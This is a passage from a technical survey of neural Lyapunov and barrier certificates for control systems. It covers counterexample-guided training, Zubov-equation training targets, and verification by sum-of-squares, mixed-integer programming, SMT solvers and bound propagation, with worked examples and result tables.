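These two counterexamples happen to be the best possible, because the valid values of a are exactly those between 0 and 1.6. The state with the largest violation is not always the most informative. In round two, the verifier could also have returned (1, −10), where the violation is larger (V' = 7.1), but that state only implies that a is below about 1.83. A learner that then tried 1.7 would have needed another round.

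The learner also has to keep both counterexamples in its data. If it kept only (1, −2), it could return to a = 0 in the third round and repeat its first mistake.

When one counterexample is added to a thousand training states, it either has little influence on a neural network or changes the network only at that state, so that it still fails right beside it. Abate and colleagues saw long sequences of counterexamples close to one another, so they add random points near each one. Fossil also follows the gradient from the counterexample towards larger violations. Both additions use far less computation than finding a second counterexample with the solver.

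Abate and colleagues tried the loop on x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, the stable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. On a disc of radius 100, a network with two squaring units, which can only represent quadratic functions, passed verification in the third round after two counterexamples. But a large verified domain does not imply a large certified region of attraction. The function V = x² + 2500y² also meets the Lyapunov inequalities on this disc, but its largest sublevel set inside the disc is an ellipse 200 wide and only 4 high.

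Changing the formula in step 3 adapts the same loop to other certificates. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) treats systems that alternate between several sets of dynamics and gives each set its own function. A state is a counterexample if any function breaks the usual rules there, or if the system can switch there and the new function does not start lower than the old one. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) covers seven properties, including "reach this set while avoiding that one". Edwards and colleagues report that most benchmarks succeeded in at least 90% of runs, typically within a minute. The networks were small, often with fewer than ten units per layer.

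### A solver in every round, or only at the end

Chang and colleagues, Abate and colleagues and Fossil all call a logic solver in each round. The solver finds violations that sampling would probably miss, and when it finds none, that check also serves as the proof. Chang and colleagues use dReal, which handles functions such as sine and tanh but works to a numerical tolerance, and they exclude a tiny ball around the equilibrium from the check. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that such a proof does not establish convergence inside the ball. For polynomial systems and networks, Abate and colleagues can use an exact solver, which does not require this exclusion.

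Solver calls are slow, so the order of the checks matters. For barrier certificates, the condition on the border B = 0 takes the longest to check. Peruffo and colleagues check it only after the candidate has passed the conditions on the initial and unsafe states, since a failure of either one already provides a counterexample.

Yang and colleagues do not use the solver during training. They look for counterexamples by projected gradient descent, a form of falsification. The search starts from random states, takes small steps in the direction that increases the violation, and moves any state that leaves the box back to its edge. For the oscillator with a = 1.9, a search could start at (1, −1), where V' = −0.1 and there is no violation. The gradient of V' there is (−1.9, −1.7). One step of size 0.2 leads to (0.62, −1.34), where V' is about +0.67, so this state is a counterexample.

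A graphics processor can run thousands of these searches at once. Yang and colleagues add the results to a growing dataset, retrain, and run a rigorous verifier only after training. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for the planar quadrotor, so repeating it in every round would make training much slower.

They conclude that counterexamples that take little compute to find are enough to guide training. The evidence is good but indirect. Their method certified the six-dimensional quadrotor, and they report that earlier methods for training a controller with its Lyapunov function had worked in at most four dimensions. But they also changed the loss and the verifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source of the counterexamples. The number of dimensions is also a crude measure of difficulty. Peruffo and colleagues used a solver in every round on an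 eight-dimensional system and finished in two rounds, but the dynamics were linear and the network had two units.

If verification waits until the end, the proof may fail after training is over. Some pipelines still verify in every round. *Hyperlyve* (2026) trains ReLU networks and checks their linear regions in parallel. It returns a counterexample from every region that fails, so each round can supply many new samples.

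### When the loop stops, and where it starts

Abate and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their loop terminates, although it often does so within a few rounds. It may run indefinitely if, for example, the template contains no valid certificate. It may also do so if dReal keeps rejecting valid candidates by returning spurious counterexamples, which are states that violate the inequalities only within the solver's tolerance. These counterexamples do no harm as extra training data.

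Even with an exact solver and a suitable template, poorly chosen proposals can prevent termination. Suppose the learner for the oscillator always picks a value just below the upper limit its data allow. Each new counterexample might lower this limit only halfway towards 1.6, so the proposals would be 1.8, just under 1.7, just under 1.65 and so on, never reaching a valid value.

When the template is linear in its coefficients and the controller is fixed, each counterexample excludes all coefficients on one side of a plane. If the learner always proposes the centre of mass of the remaining region, each counterexample removes at least 37% of that region's volume. The loop must therefore end if the coefficients come from a bounded set, the valid ones fill some volume within it, and the verifier always either proves a candidate valid or finds a counterexample. For the oscillator, with a between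 −2 and 2, this rule proposes a = 0 and then a = 1, which is valid. The argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because they don't depend linearly on their weights.

In practice, people set a limit. Fossil stops when it finds a proof or times out. *Neural-NPV Control* ends its first stage of training when fewer than 1% of the searched states are counterexamples and their number has not grown for 100 iterations. This is a sensible point to move on, but it proves nothing about the remaining violations.

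The success of training depends on the initial parameters. Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn good controllers from random parameters, so they start from the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linear approximation of the system near its equilibrium. The candidate Lyapunov function V can start from random weights. Li and colleagues argue that training on counterexamples can usually only refine a controller and Lyapunov function that already work, because from a bad start new counterexamples appear faster than training can remove them. They add that starting from the linear-quadratic regulator tends to keep the certified region small, and that finding a suitable regulator for a new system takes expert knowledge.

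### Zubov's equation as a training target

Li and colleagues replace the expert's starting point with a first stage of training that aims at a specific function. Most Lyapunov functions certify only part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes functions that mark out all of it. Suppose that W is zero at the equilibrium, lies strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set A, tends to 1 at the edge of A, and satisfies

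∇W(x)·g(x) = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W(x))

for some function Ψ that is positive away from the equilibrium. Then A is exactly the region of attraction.

One such function is

W(x) = tanh(α ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, and α and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the state is from the equilibrium over time. If the trajectory converges quickly, W is small. If it never converges, the integral is infinite and W = 1.

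For x' = −x + x³, with α = 1 and p = 2, the integral has a closed form, which gives W = x²/(2 − x²) for |x| < 1 and W = 1 elsewhere. W rises from 0 at the origin to 1 at x = ±1, the boundary of the region of attraction. The loss described earlier would also accept V = x² on any smaller interval, without indicating that the interval could be enlarged.

A learner can't simulate every trajectory forever, so Li and colleagues split the integral. They simulate for a short time T, as little as a hundredth of a second, and use the network's own value at the point reached to stand for the rest:

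W(x) = tanh(α ∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T))).

Reinforcement learning uses the same idea when it estimates the value of a position from the value of the next one. The loss for V combines this target with the error in Zubov's equation. It also includes penalties that push V towards 0 at the equilibrium and towards 1 on the border of a box twice the size of the training domain. A separate term trains the controller to make the current V decrease.

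The learner also uses the function to choose where to sample. States with V below a threshold near 1 are probably inside the region, and states with V almost equal to 1 are probably outside. Li and colleagues use gradient steps to move random states into each group, then train on a batch containing both. This keeps the training data balanced in higher dimensions, where uniform sampling does not.

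The training box grows during training. At regular intervals, the method simulates trajectories from states inside the estimated region, keeps those that converge, and stretches the box to include the farthest points they visit. It then enlarges the box a little more, so that the box still grows when trajectories only move inwards. For the double integrator, a mass on a frictionless line pushed by a limited force, the box grew from ±1 in position and velocity to ±27.6 and ±9.6. For the cart-pole, it grew from ±0.4 in every variable to between ±3.6 and ±13.2, depending on the variable.

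The second stage is a loop that uses gradient searches to find counterexamples, which are states where V fails to decrease, and penalises them. The searches cover a band that excludes a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Two more terms keep V near its earlier values at the equilibrium and near 1 at the edge of the box, so that repairs in one place do not deform the whole region. A fixed-size buffer keeps only the worst violations. The two stages together took between 15 and 51 minutes for the two-dimensional systems, about two hours for the cart-pole and about five hours for the planar quadrotor.

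### Region sizes, and how far each was checked

Li and colleagues compared their regions with those from three methods for discrete-time systems: Yang and colleagues' method, the one in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), and that of Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, who train on the verifier's own bounds. They left out two continuous-time methods because of a basic error. In a path-following task, Chang and colleagues' released code forces the controller's output to zero at the target, but staying there requires a nonzero input. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and the claimed convergence to it does not follow.

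The sizes below are average volumes in state space, with five training runs for each method, so they are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues | Ratio | How they checked their result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | proof |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | proof |
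| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | proof |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 380 | gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 150,000 | gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | – | gradient search |
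| Full quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | – | simulated trajectories |

Their method reached the level of checking shown in every run, whereas the best earlier cart-pole result came from a method that succeeded in only one run in five. The abstract reports an improvement of 5 to 150,000 times, but for three of the two-dimensional systems the averages differ by less than a factor of four. The largest ratios also make the improvement seem more dramatic than it is, because volume multiplies over dimensions. A factor of 150,000 in six dimensions corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each direction, which is still a big difference for a drone recovering from a gust of wind.

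V is not exactly zero at the equilibrium, so the verifier excludes a small sublevel set around it. It proves that every trajectory from the certified region enters this small set in finite time and stays there, but not that the trajectory converges to the equilibrium. In the examples Li and colleagues list, the excluded set makes up less than 0.1% of the region. The cart-pole proof took most of a day.

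To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed them one at a time:

| Training on the cart-pole | Formally verified | Passed gradient search | Simulated trajectories converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with Zubov-guided sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both stages, with random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

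The planar quadrotor results followed the same pattern, except that the full region was not formally verified. In the row for the first stage alone, every simulated trajectory converged, so the controller would have passed ordinary engineering tests, yet a gradient search still found states where V did not decrease. The second stage was meant to remove those violations. The last row supports the claim that counterexamples can't make up for a bad starting point, but it doesn't test a loop that starts from a linear regulator, as most earlier methods do.

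For the six-dimensional systems, the evidence is that a strong gradient search found no counterexample. The exception is the planar quadrotor, for which the verifier proved that trajectories starting in a smaller set, V ≤ 0.2, never leave it. The verifier only had to check a thin band around the set's border. The proof does not show that the drone settles.

The evidence for the twelve-dimensional quadrotor is weaker still. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories from the estimated region, and all of them converged. If the starting states were independent random draws, this gives 95% confidence that at most about three in a million such states fail. But longer gradient searches often found counterexamples even after prolonged refinement. In those runs V is therefore a false certificate for the region, although the controller may well stabilise the drone from every state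 in it.

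## Certification with polynomial optimisation, mixed-integer programs and logic solvers

Sum-of-squares programming, mixed-integer programming and SMT solvers can all prove that a candidate has no violations, which a gradient search cannot do. Each handles only certain kinds of formula, so the choice of verifier depends largely on the form of the candidate and the dynamics.

### Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares

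A sum-of-squares test takes a polynomial p that should never be negative, such as −V'. It looks for a way to write it as

p(x) = zᵀQz,

where z is a list of monomials (products of powers of the state variables) and Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z, then p cannot be negative. Such a matrix also factors as Q = LᵀL, so p is the sum of the squared entries of Lz.

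The training loop for the damped oscillator x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂ ended with the candidate V = x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂ + x₂². With z = (x₁, x₂),

−V' = 0.8x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂ + 1.2x₂², so Q = [[0.8, 0.4], [0.4, 1.2]].

A symmetric 2×2 matrix is positive definite exactly when its top-left entry and its determinant are both positive. Here the entry is 0.8 and the determinant is 0.8·1.2 − 0.4² = 0.8, so V decreases everywhere except at the origin. The matrix of V itself, [[1, 0.4], [0.4, 1]], has top-left entry 1 and determinant 0.84, so V is positive everywhere except at the origin. V is therefore a Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

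The loop's second proposal has 1.9 in place of 0.8, so the matrix of −V' is [[1.9, 0.95], [0.95, 0.1]], with a determinant of about −0.71. The eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue points along (1, −2.32), and V' is about +1.98 at that state, which makes it a counterexample. For quadratic functions, the test either proves the inequality or produces a counterexample.

From degree four upwards, a polynomial has more than one matrix Q. Take p = x⁴ − x² + 1 and z = (1, x, x²). The x² term can come from x·x or from 1·x², so every matrix

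[[1, 0, −s], [0, 2s − 1, 0], [−s, 0, 1]]

represents p, whatever the number s. The choice s = 0 puts −1 on the diagonal and proves nothing. Any s between ½ and 1 makes the matrix positive semidefinite, and s = 1 gives p = (x² − 1)² + x². Larger problems have many such free numbers, and choosing them so that Q is positive semidefinite is a semidefinite program.

If the solver finds no suitable Q, we usually still don't know whether p is nonnegative, because p may be nonnegative without being a sum of squares, like the Motzkin polynomial. The failed search also doesn't provide a state where p is negative.

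### Multipliers, and the size of the matrix

Multipliers can restrict a proof to any region of the form q(x) ≥ 0, not just to a sublevel set of V. The solver looks for two sums of squares, s₀ and the multiplier s₁, with

p = s₀ + s₁·q.

This makes p non-negative inside the region and leaves it free to be negative outside.

The system x' = x³ + u with the controller u = −4x and V = x² is an example. Its −V' is negative for |x| > 2, so no sum of squares can equal it. On the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, where 2.25 − x² ≥ 0, the multiplier 2x² works:

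−V' = 8x² − 2x⁴ = 3.5x² + 2x²·(2.25 − x²).

The term 3.5x² also shows that the decrease is strict away from the origin. If several inequalities define the region, each gets its own multiplier. The multiplier for an equation h(x) = 0 can take either sign, since its product with h is zero wherever the equation holds. When V is fixed, the identity is linear in the unknown coefficients, so the search remains convex.

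The main cost is the size of Q. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, z has up to (n + d)!/(n!·d!) entries, which is also the number of rows of Q:

| Variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |

A symmetric matrix with 1,820 rows has about 1.7 million distinct entries. General-purpose semidefinite solvers become very slow or run out of memory at much smaller sizes, so people reduce the problem by leaving out monomials they expect not to need.

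### Neural controllers in a sum-of-squares program

A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, but a single unit y = max(0, v) has an exact description in polynomial constraints:

y ≥ 0, y − v ≥ 0, y(y − v) = 0.

The equation restricts y to 0 or v, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) use this description to check trained controllers on discrete-time systems with polynomial dynamics. They treat each unit's output as an extra variable and attach multipliers to its constraints. Only the controller is learned, and the semidefinite program finds V and the proof together.

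Smooth activation functions like tanh have no such description. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that polynomial constraints can only enclose them. For example, the constraints can require the output y to lie between −1 and 1 and also between 0 and the input v. At v = 2 this allows every y from 0 to 1, whereas tanh(2) is about 0.96. The Lyapunov function V then has to decrease for all of those outputs, so the test may fail for a stable controller.

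Their remedy is to build the network from similar functions that do satisfy a polynomial equation. For instance, replacing the 0 in the ReLU equation with 0.48 makes the positive solution y a smooth curve that stays within about 0.1 of softplus, a common smooth version of ReLU. This helps with new controllers, but an existing tanh network would need retraining or an additional argument about the difference between tanh and its replacement.

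A sum-of-squares proof can also be correct but establish inequalities that don't imply stability. Earlier versions of the method looked for a non-negative V that decreases on a chosen region. Detailleur and colleagues show that the unstable system x(k+1) = 2x passes this test on the interval |x| ≤ ½, with V = (x² − 4)²/5. In one step V falls by 4.8x² − 3x⁴, which is positive on the interval except at zero. V falls because it has a peak at the origin and the state moves away from it.

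The earlier versions therefore ran a second optimisation to find a sublevel set of V that contains the origin and fits inside the region. No such set exists in the example, because V is 3.2 at the origin and only about 2.8 at the ends of the interval. Detailleur and colleagues instead make the region an unknown and require that no step leaves it, so any solution proves stability on the whole region. This brings back products of unknowns, which they handle by alternating between enlarging the region and reshaping it, without ever shrinking it.

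They tried this on a system that has two state variables and a limited input, and that no controller can stabilise from every state. The neural network controller had two hidden layers of five ReLU units and was trained on 62,500 samples to imitate a controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. After seven rounds, the certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the planning controller can find a plan, but it included some states outside that set.

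Even this small example is difficult for the method. The polynomials have 30 variables once two more units are added to limit the input and every variable is copied for the next time step. A full matrix for degree six would have 5,456 rows, so the researchers used a sparse selection of terms. The solver also stops at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which leaves rounding errors. In their comparison of tools, Edwards and colleagues mark SOSTOOLS, a widely used sum-of-squares package, as not sound.

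### Encoding a ReLU network with binary variables

Mixed-integer programming takes advantage of the fact that a ReLU network is linear once we know which units are active. It gives each unit a binary variable a, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the unit's input v always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode y = max(0, v) as

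y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ v − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = v, and the first then requires v ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires v ≤ 0. The encoding is therefore exact. If a unit's bounds show that v never changes sign, the unit is linear on the whole region and needs no binary variable.

The verifier then maximises the violation over the region. Consider the system x(k+1) = 1.5x + u, where u = −x but a weak motor cuts u off at ±1. Let V = |x|, and require V to shrink by at least 1% per step. The violation is V(x(k+1)) − 0.99V(x(k)), which is linear on each of a few intervals:

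- Over |x| ≤ 3, the maximum is 0.53, at x = ±3. This is a counterexample, because the state moves from 3 to 3.5.
- Over |x| ≤ 1.9, the maximum is 0, at the origin only. This proves the decrease, and the interval is a sublevel set of V, so it belongs to the region of attraction. The true region is |x| < 2.

To find the maximum, the solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true one. If the bound is too loose, the solver picks a unit, fixes its a to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and solves the linear program for each copy. It discards any copy whose bound rules out a violation and keeps splitting the others in the same way as needed.

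The number of copies the solver needs depends on the bounds l and u. At v = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow any y up to 0.5 if the bounds are ±1, and up to 5 if they are ±10. In a test on handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds of solving time per image when they computed the bounds for the small set of inputs being checked, and 56 seconds when they computed them for all valid images.

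They could also verify image classifiers with more than 100,000 units, because most units never changed sign under tiny changes to the image. Controllers are unlikely to benefit as much, because a Lyapunov condition has to hold on a wide region of states, where many more units switch on and off.

The bounds must also be valid. If someone guesses u = 10 and the input can reach 50, the constraints exclude every state where the input exceeds 10, and the solver may miss a counterexample there. No single guess is safe for all candidates, since multiplying a Lyapunov function by 1,000 gives another Lyapunov function. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* therefore computes the bounds by propagating the range of states through the network layer by layer.

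### Piecewise-linear dynamics

The whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program only if the dynamics are piecewise linear too. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) met this requirement by training a third network to imitate the system's equations of motion. The controller, the Lyapunov function and the dynamics were all networks of leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs and, like ordinary ReLUs, take one binary variable each. The verifier solved two maximisations over a box, one for positivity and one for decrease. It either proved both conditions or returned the worst counterexample, along with others found during the search.

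Dai and colleagues compared two ways of using these results. The first adds the counterexamples to the training data. The second trains directly on the worst violation. Once the binary variables are fixed at their optimal values, this violation is an explicit function of the network weights, so one can compute its gradient. Average times on fairly small boxes, including training, were:

| System | State variables | Adding counterexamples | Training on the worst violation |
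|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 66 hours |

Two failed runs are missing from the average of 16 minutes, and the figures for the full quadrotor come from only three runs.

In 10,000 simulations with the original equations, the learned controller brought the planar quadrotor to its target 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for a linear-quadratic regulator. But the proof applies to the imitation network, not to those equations. The imitation network was less accurate for the full quadrotor because a more accurate one would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the full quadrotor with the original equations, V sometimes increased, although the quadrotor always reached its target.

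A second weakness is in how Dai and colleagues estimate the region of attraction. They minimise V over the boundary of the verified box and use the minimum as the threshold for the sublevel set. This would be enough in continuous time, because a trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave the box. In discrete time, a single step can jump over the boundary and land outside the box, where V may be below the threshold but the inequalities have not been verified. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* fixes this by minimising V over a shell around the box that is as thick as the longest possible jump.

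The same paper also removes the need for an imitation network. It divides the domain into small boxes and finds linear lower and upper bounds on the true dynamics in each. The solver may choose any next state between these bounds, so a proof also covers the true system. If a counterexample arises only because the bounds are loose, the method splits the box and tries again. Training and verification together took about 8 seconds for a pendulum, up to 1.6 hours for a cart-pole and 13 hours on average for a six-dimensional aircraft model.

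Much of that speed comes from the gradient search, which takes little compute. When the exact solver found all the counterexamples for the pendulum instead, the time rose from 8 seconds to more than 300, and the success rate fell from 100% to 80%. In the worst case, the solver's work doubles with each additional unit that can switch on or off.

### Asking a logic solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver decides whether a formula can be true for some values of its variables. To check a candidate, we give the solver the negation of the required inequalities. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) proves the candidate valid, while "sat" comes with a counterexample.

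For polynomials, the solver Z3 can settle the query exactly. One method it can use, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so one test point per cell is enough. For example, the only root of −V' = 2x²(4 − x²) between −1.5 and 1.5 is 0, so testing −1, 0 and 1 covers the whole interval. The number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

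An exact solver also finds violations that random sampling would almost surely miss. Edwards and colleagues introduce their tool Fossil with the system x₁' = x₂ − x₁³, x₂' = −x₁. For V = x₁² + x₂², the rate of change is −2x₁⁴, which is negative except on the line x₁ = 0, where it is zero. A random sample lands on that line with probability zero, but a solver searching for violations can return a point on it, such as (0, 1). This V therefore fails the strict Lyapunov condition, although the system is stable.

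### Why "delta-sat" proves nothing

Many robots have sines and cosines in their equations of motion, and many networks use tanh. Once a formula may contain sine, no algorithm can decide every query. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get around this by relaxing the question. They choose a small number δ > 0 and loosen each condition by δ, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ and f ≥ 0 becomes, in effect, f ≥ −δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

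- "unsat": the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat": the loosened formula has a solution.

Every solution of the original formula also solves the loosened one, so at least one of the two answers is always correct. Both are correct when only the loosened formula has a solution, and the solver may then return either. "Unsat" proves that the candidate is valid, while "δ-sat" may mean a real violation or a valid candidate that satisfies its inequality by less than δ.

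For x' = −sin x with V = x², the derivative is V' = −2x·sin x. On the interval from 0.1 to 3, V' is never above −0.019. With δ = 0.001, even the loosened condition V' ≥ −0.001 has no solution there, so the solver must return "unsat". If the interval is extended to 3.1415, just short of π, V' is still negative everywhere, but it is only about −0.0006 at the right-hand end. The solver may then return "δ-sat" with that endpoint, although it is not a counterexample. With δ = 0.0001, the solver would have to return "unsat".

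The same thing happens near any equilibrium, because V' goes to zero there, so users of such a solver exclude a small ball around it. For the oscillator and its Lyapunov function V = x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂ + x₂², a radius of 0.043 is enough when δ = 0.001, since V and −V' both exceed 0.001 outside that disc.

Gao and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem is decidable whenever the variables have bounded ranges. A computable function on a bounded domain can change only by a limited amount between nearby points, so checking a fine enough grid is enough to decide the problem. With exponential and trigonometric functions, the relaxed problem is NP-complete.

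The solver dReal avoids the grid by working with intervals. It computes a range for each expression over a box of states, discards the parts of the box that can't contain a solution, and splits what remains. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), it can also produce a proof of its answer that an interactive theorem prover can check. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the approach to formulas that combine "there exists" with "for all", so the solver can search for unknown coefficients as well as check them.

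### An exact test for ReLU barrier certificates

Suppose a ReLU network h is a candidate barrier certificate whose safe states are those where h ≥ 0. The usual condition on the border h = 0 uses the gradient of h, but a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. Some earlier verifiers assigned the ReLU function a slope at its kink. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise this as not rigorous.

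They prove a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. On each linear region of the network, h(x) = wᵀx + b for some vector w and number b. Only the regions that contain a full-dimensional piece of the border matter, not those that merely touch it at a corner. Trajectories can never leave the set h ≥ 0 exactly when, in each of these regions,

wᵀf(x) ≥ 0 at every state x of the region with h(x) = 0,

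where x' = f(x) is the closed loop. A state on a kink belongs to several regions and has to pass the test for each.

For example, h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is a network of four ReLU units, and its border is a diamond. Under x' = −x, the upper right side has w = (−1, −1), so wᵀf = x₁ + x₂ = 1. The other sides give the same value, so the diamond is invariant. Under the rotation x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁, the velocity at the corner (1, 0) is (0, −1). At that corner, wᵀf is 1 for the upper right side but −1 for the lower right side, where w = (−1, 1). The test fails, and the trajectory from (1, 0) follows a circle that leaves the diamond.

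The non-strict inequality is safe here because w is never zero where the border passes. This follows from Ren and colleagues' assumption that h has no flat piece at height zero. The inequality is not safe for B = x³, which is flat at its border.

The algorithm picks one state with h > 0 and one with h < 0, then repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a region that the border crosses. It uses linear programs to find which sides of that region the border crosses, moves to the neighbouring regions across those sides, and repeats until there are no new regions to visit. If the border is connected, this finds every region it crosses. An earlier exact condition also required checking every combination of regions that meet. If ten regions meet at a point, there are 1,023 combinations to check but at most ten individual regions.

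In each region, the verifier minimises wᵀf over the border. For linear dynamics this is a linear program, so the result is exact. For nonlinear dynamics, an optimiser first looks for a negative value, which would refute the certificate. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. Similar checks cover the initial and unsafe sets.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems:

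| System | State variables | Proved | Refuted | Fastest run | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 32 units, 4 seconds | 96 + 96 units, 13 minutes |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 32 units, 5 seconds | 96 + 96 units, 5.5 hours |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 + 8 units, 8 seconds | 24 + 24 units, 6.3 hours |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 + 8 units, 6 minutes | 12 + 12 units, 8.6 hours |

The earlier exact method proved only five of these certificates, all for the two-dimensional system. It could not refute any, and its proofs were valid only if the optimiser had found the true minimum. The new method was also faster in every case but one.

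The method settled all 24 cases, but this isn't guaranteed for nonlinear systems, since dReal may return "δ-sat". The number of linear regions also limits how far the method scales. For Linear4d, increasing a single layer from 16 to 48 units raised the time from 10 seconds to 2.8 hours, even though each check was only a linear program.

### Choosing between the three

These verifiers are best suited to small networks and low-dimensional systems. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, argue that all three typically scale poorly because, unlike bound propagation, they make little use of graphics processors. The dimensions below are rough guides, since the polynomial degree and the number of network units matter at least as much.

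| Verifier | Functions it accepts | Guarantee | Typical number of state variables | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares programming | Polynomials; ReLU networks with extra variables | Algebraic proof, subject to rounding; usually no counterexample | 2 with a small network; up to about 10 for polynomials of low degree | Finds no sum of squares for a valid inequality, or runs out of memory |
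| Mixed-integer programming | Piecewise-linear networks and dynamics; other dynamics through linear bounds | Proof or worst counterexample | 2 to 6, in one case 12 | Runs out of time as more units can switch on or off |
| SMT solver for polynomials (Z3) | Polynomials, including piecewise ones | Proof or exact counterexample | 2 to 4 | Runs out of time as variables are added |
| δ-complete SMT solver (dReal) | Also sine, exponential and tanh | "Unsat" is a proof; "δ-sat" is inconclusive | 2 to 6 | Returns "δ-sat" where the margin is small, especially near the equilibrium, or runs out of time |

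## Certification by propagating bounds and splitting the domain

Bound propagation replaces every nonlinear operation in a formula with a straight line below it and another above, then combines these lines into a guaranteed lower bound on the whole formula. On a large region this bound is usually too low to prove anything, so the verifier cuts the region into smaller boxes, where straight lines fit better. Both steps consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The leading verifier of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, which Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used for their proofs for the pendulum, cart-pole and planar quadrotor.

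The verifier has to show that F(x) > 0 at every state x in a box, a region that limits each coordinate to an interval. In discrete time, F(x) might be V(x) − V(G(x)), the amount by which the Lyapunov function V falls in one step of the dynamics G.

### From a formula to a graph of bounded operations

The verifier first writes F as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation and each edge passes a result to the next node. Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial on using alpha-beta-CROWN for control gives the example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, whose four operations are doubling, subtracting 1, applying ReLU and adding 3. The graph of a Lyapunov condition contains the controller, the dynamics and V. The verifier needs only a linear lower and upper bound for each operation, so it supports sine, tanh, exponentials, division and many others, and the controller, dynamics and V don't have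 to be polynomial or piecewise linear.

For a ReLU unit y = max(0, v), the bounds depend on the range of its input. Suppose that v always lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then y = v, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0, so both of these cases are exact. If l < 0 < u, the bounds are

αv ≤ y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u).

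A product pq needs planes instead of lines. Let p lie between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂. Then p − p₁ and q − q₁ are both non-negative, and so is their product. Expanding (p − p₁)(q − q₁) ≥ 0 gives the first of the four McCormick bounds, and the other three follow in the same way:

- pq ≥ q₁p + p₁q − p₁q₁
- pq ≥ q₂p + p₂q − p₂q₂
- pq ≤ q₂p + p₁q − p₁q₂
- pq ≤ q₁p + p₂q − p₂q₁

Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds. For a curved function such as sine, the verifier uses chords and tangents as bounds. Where the curve bends downwards, for example, a chord lies below it and a tangent above it.

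### Combining the bounds from the output back to the input

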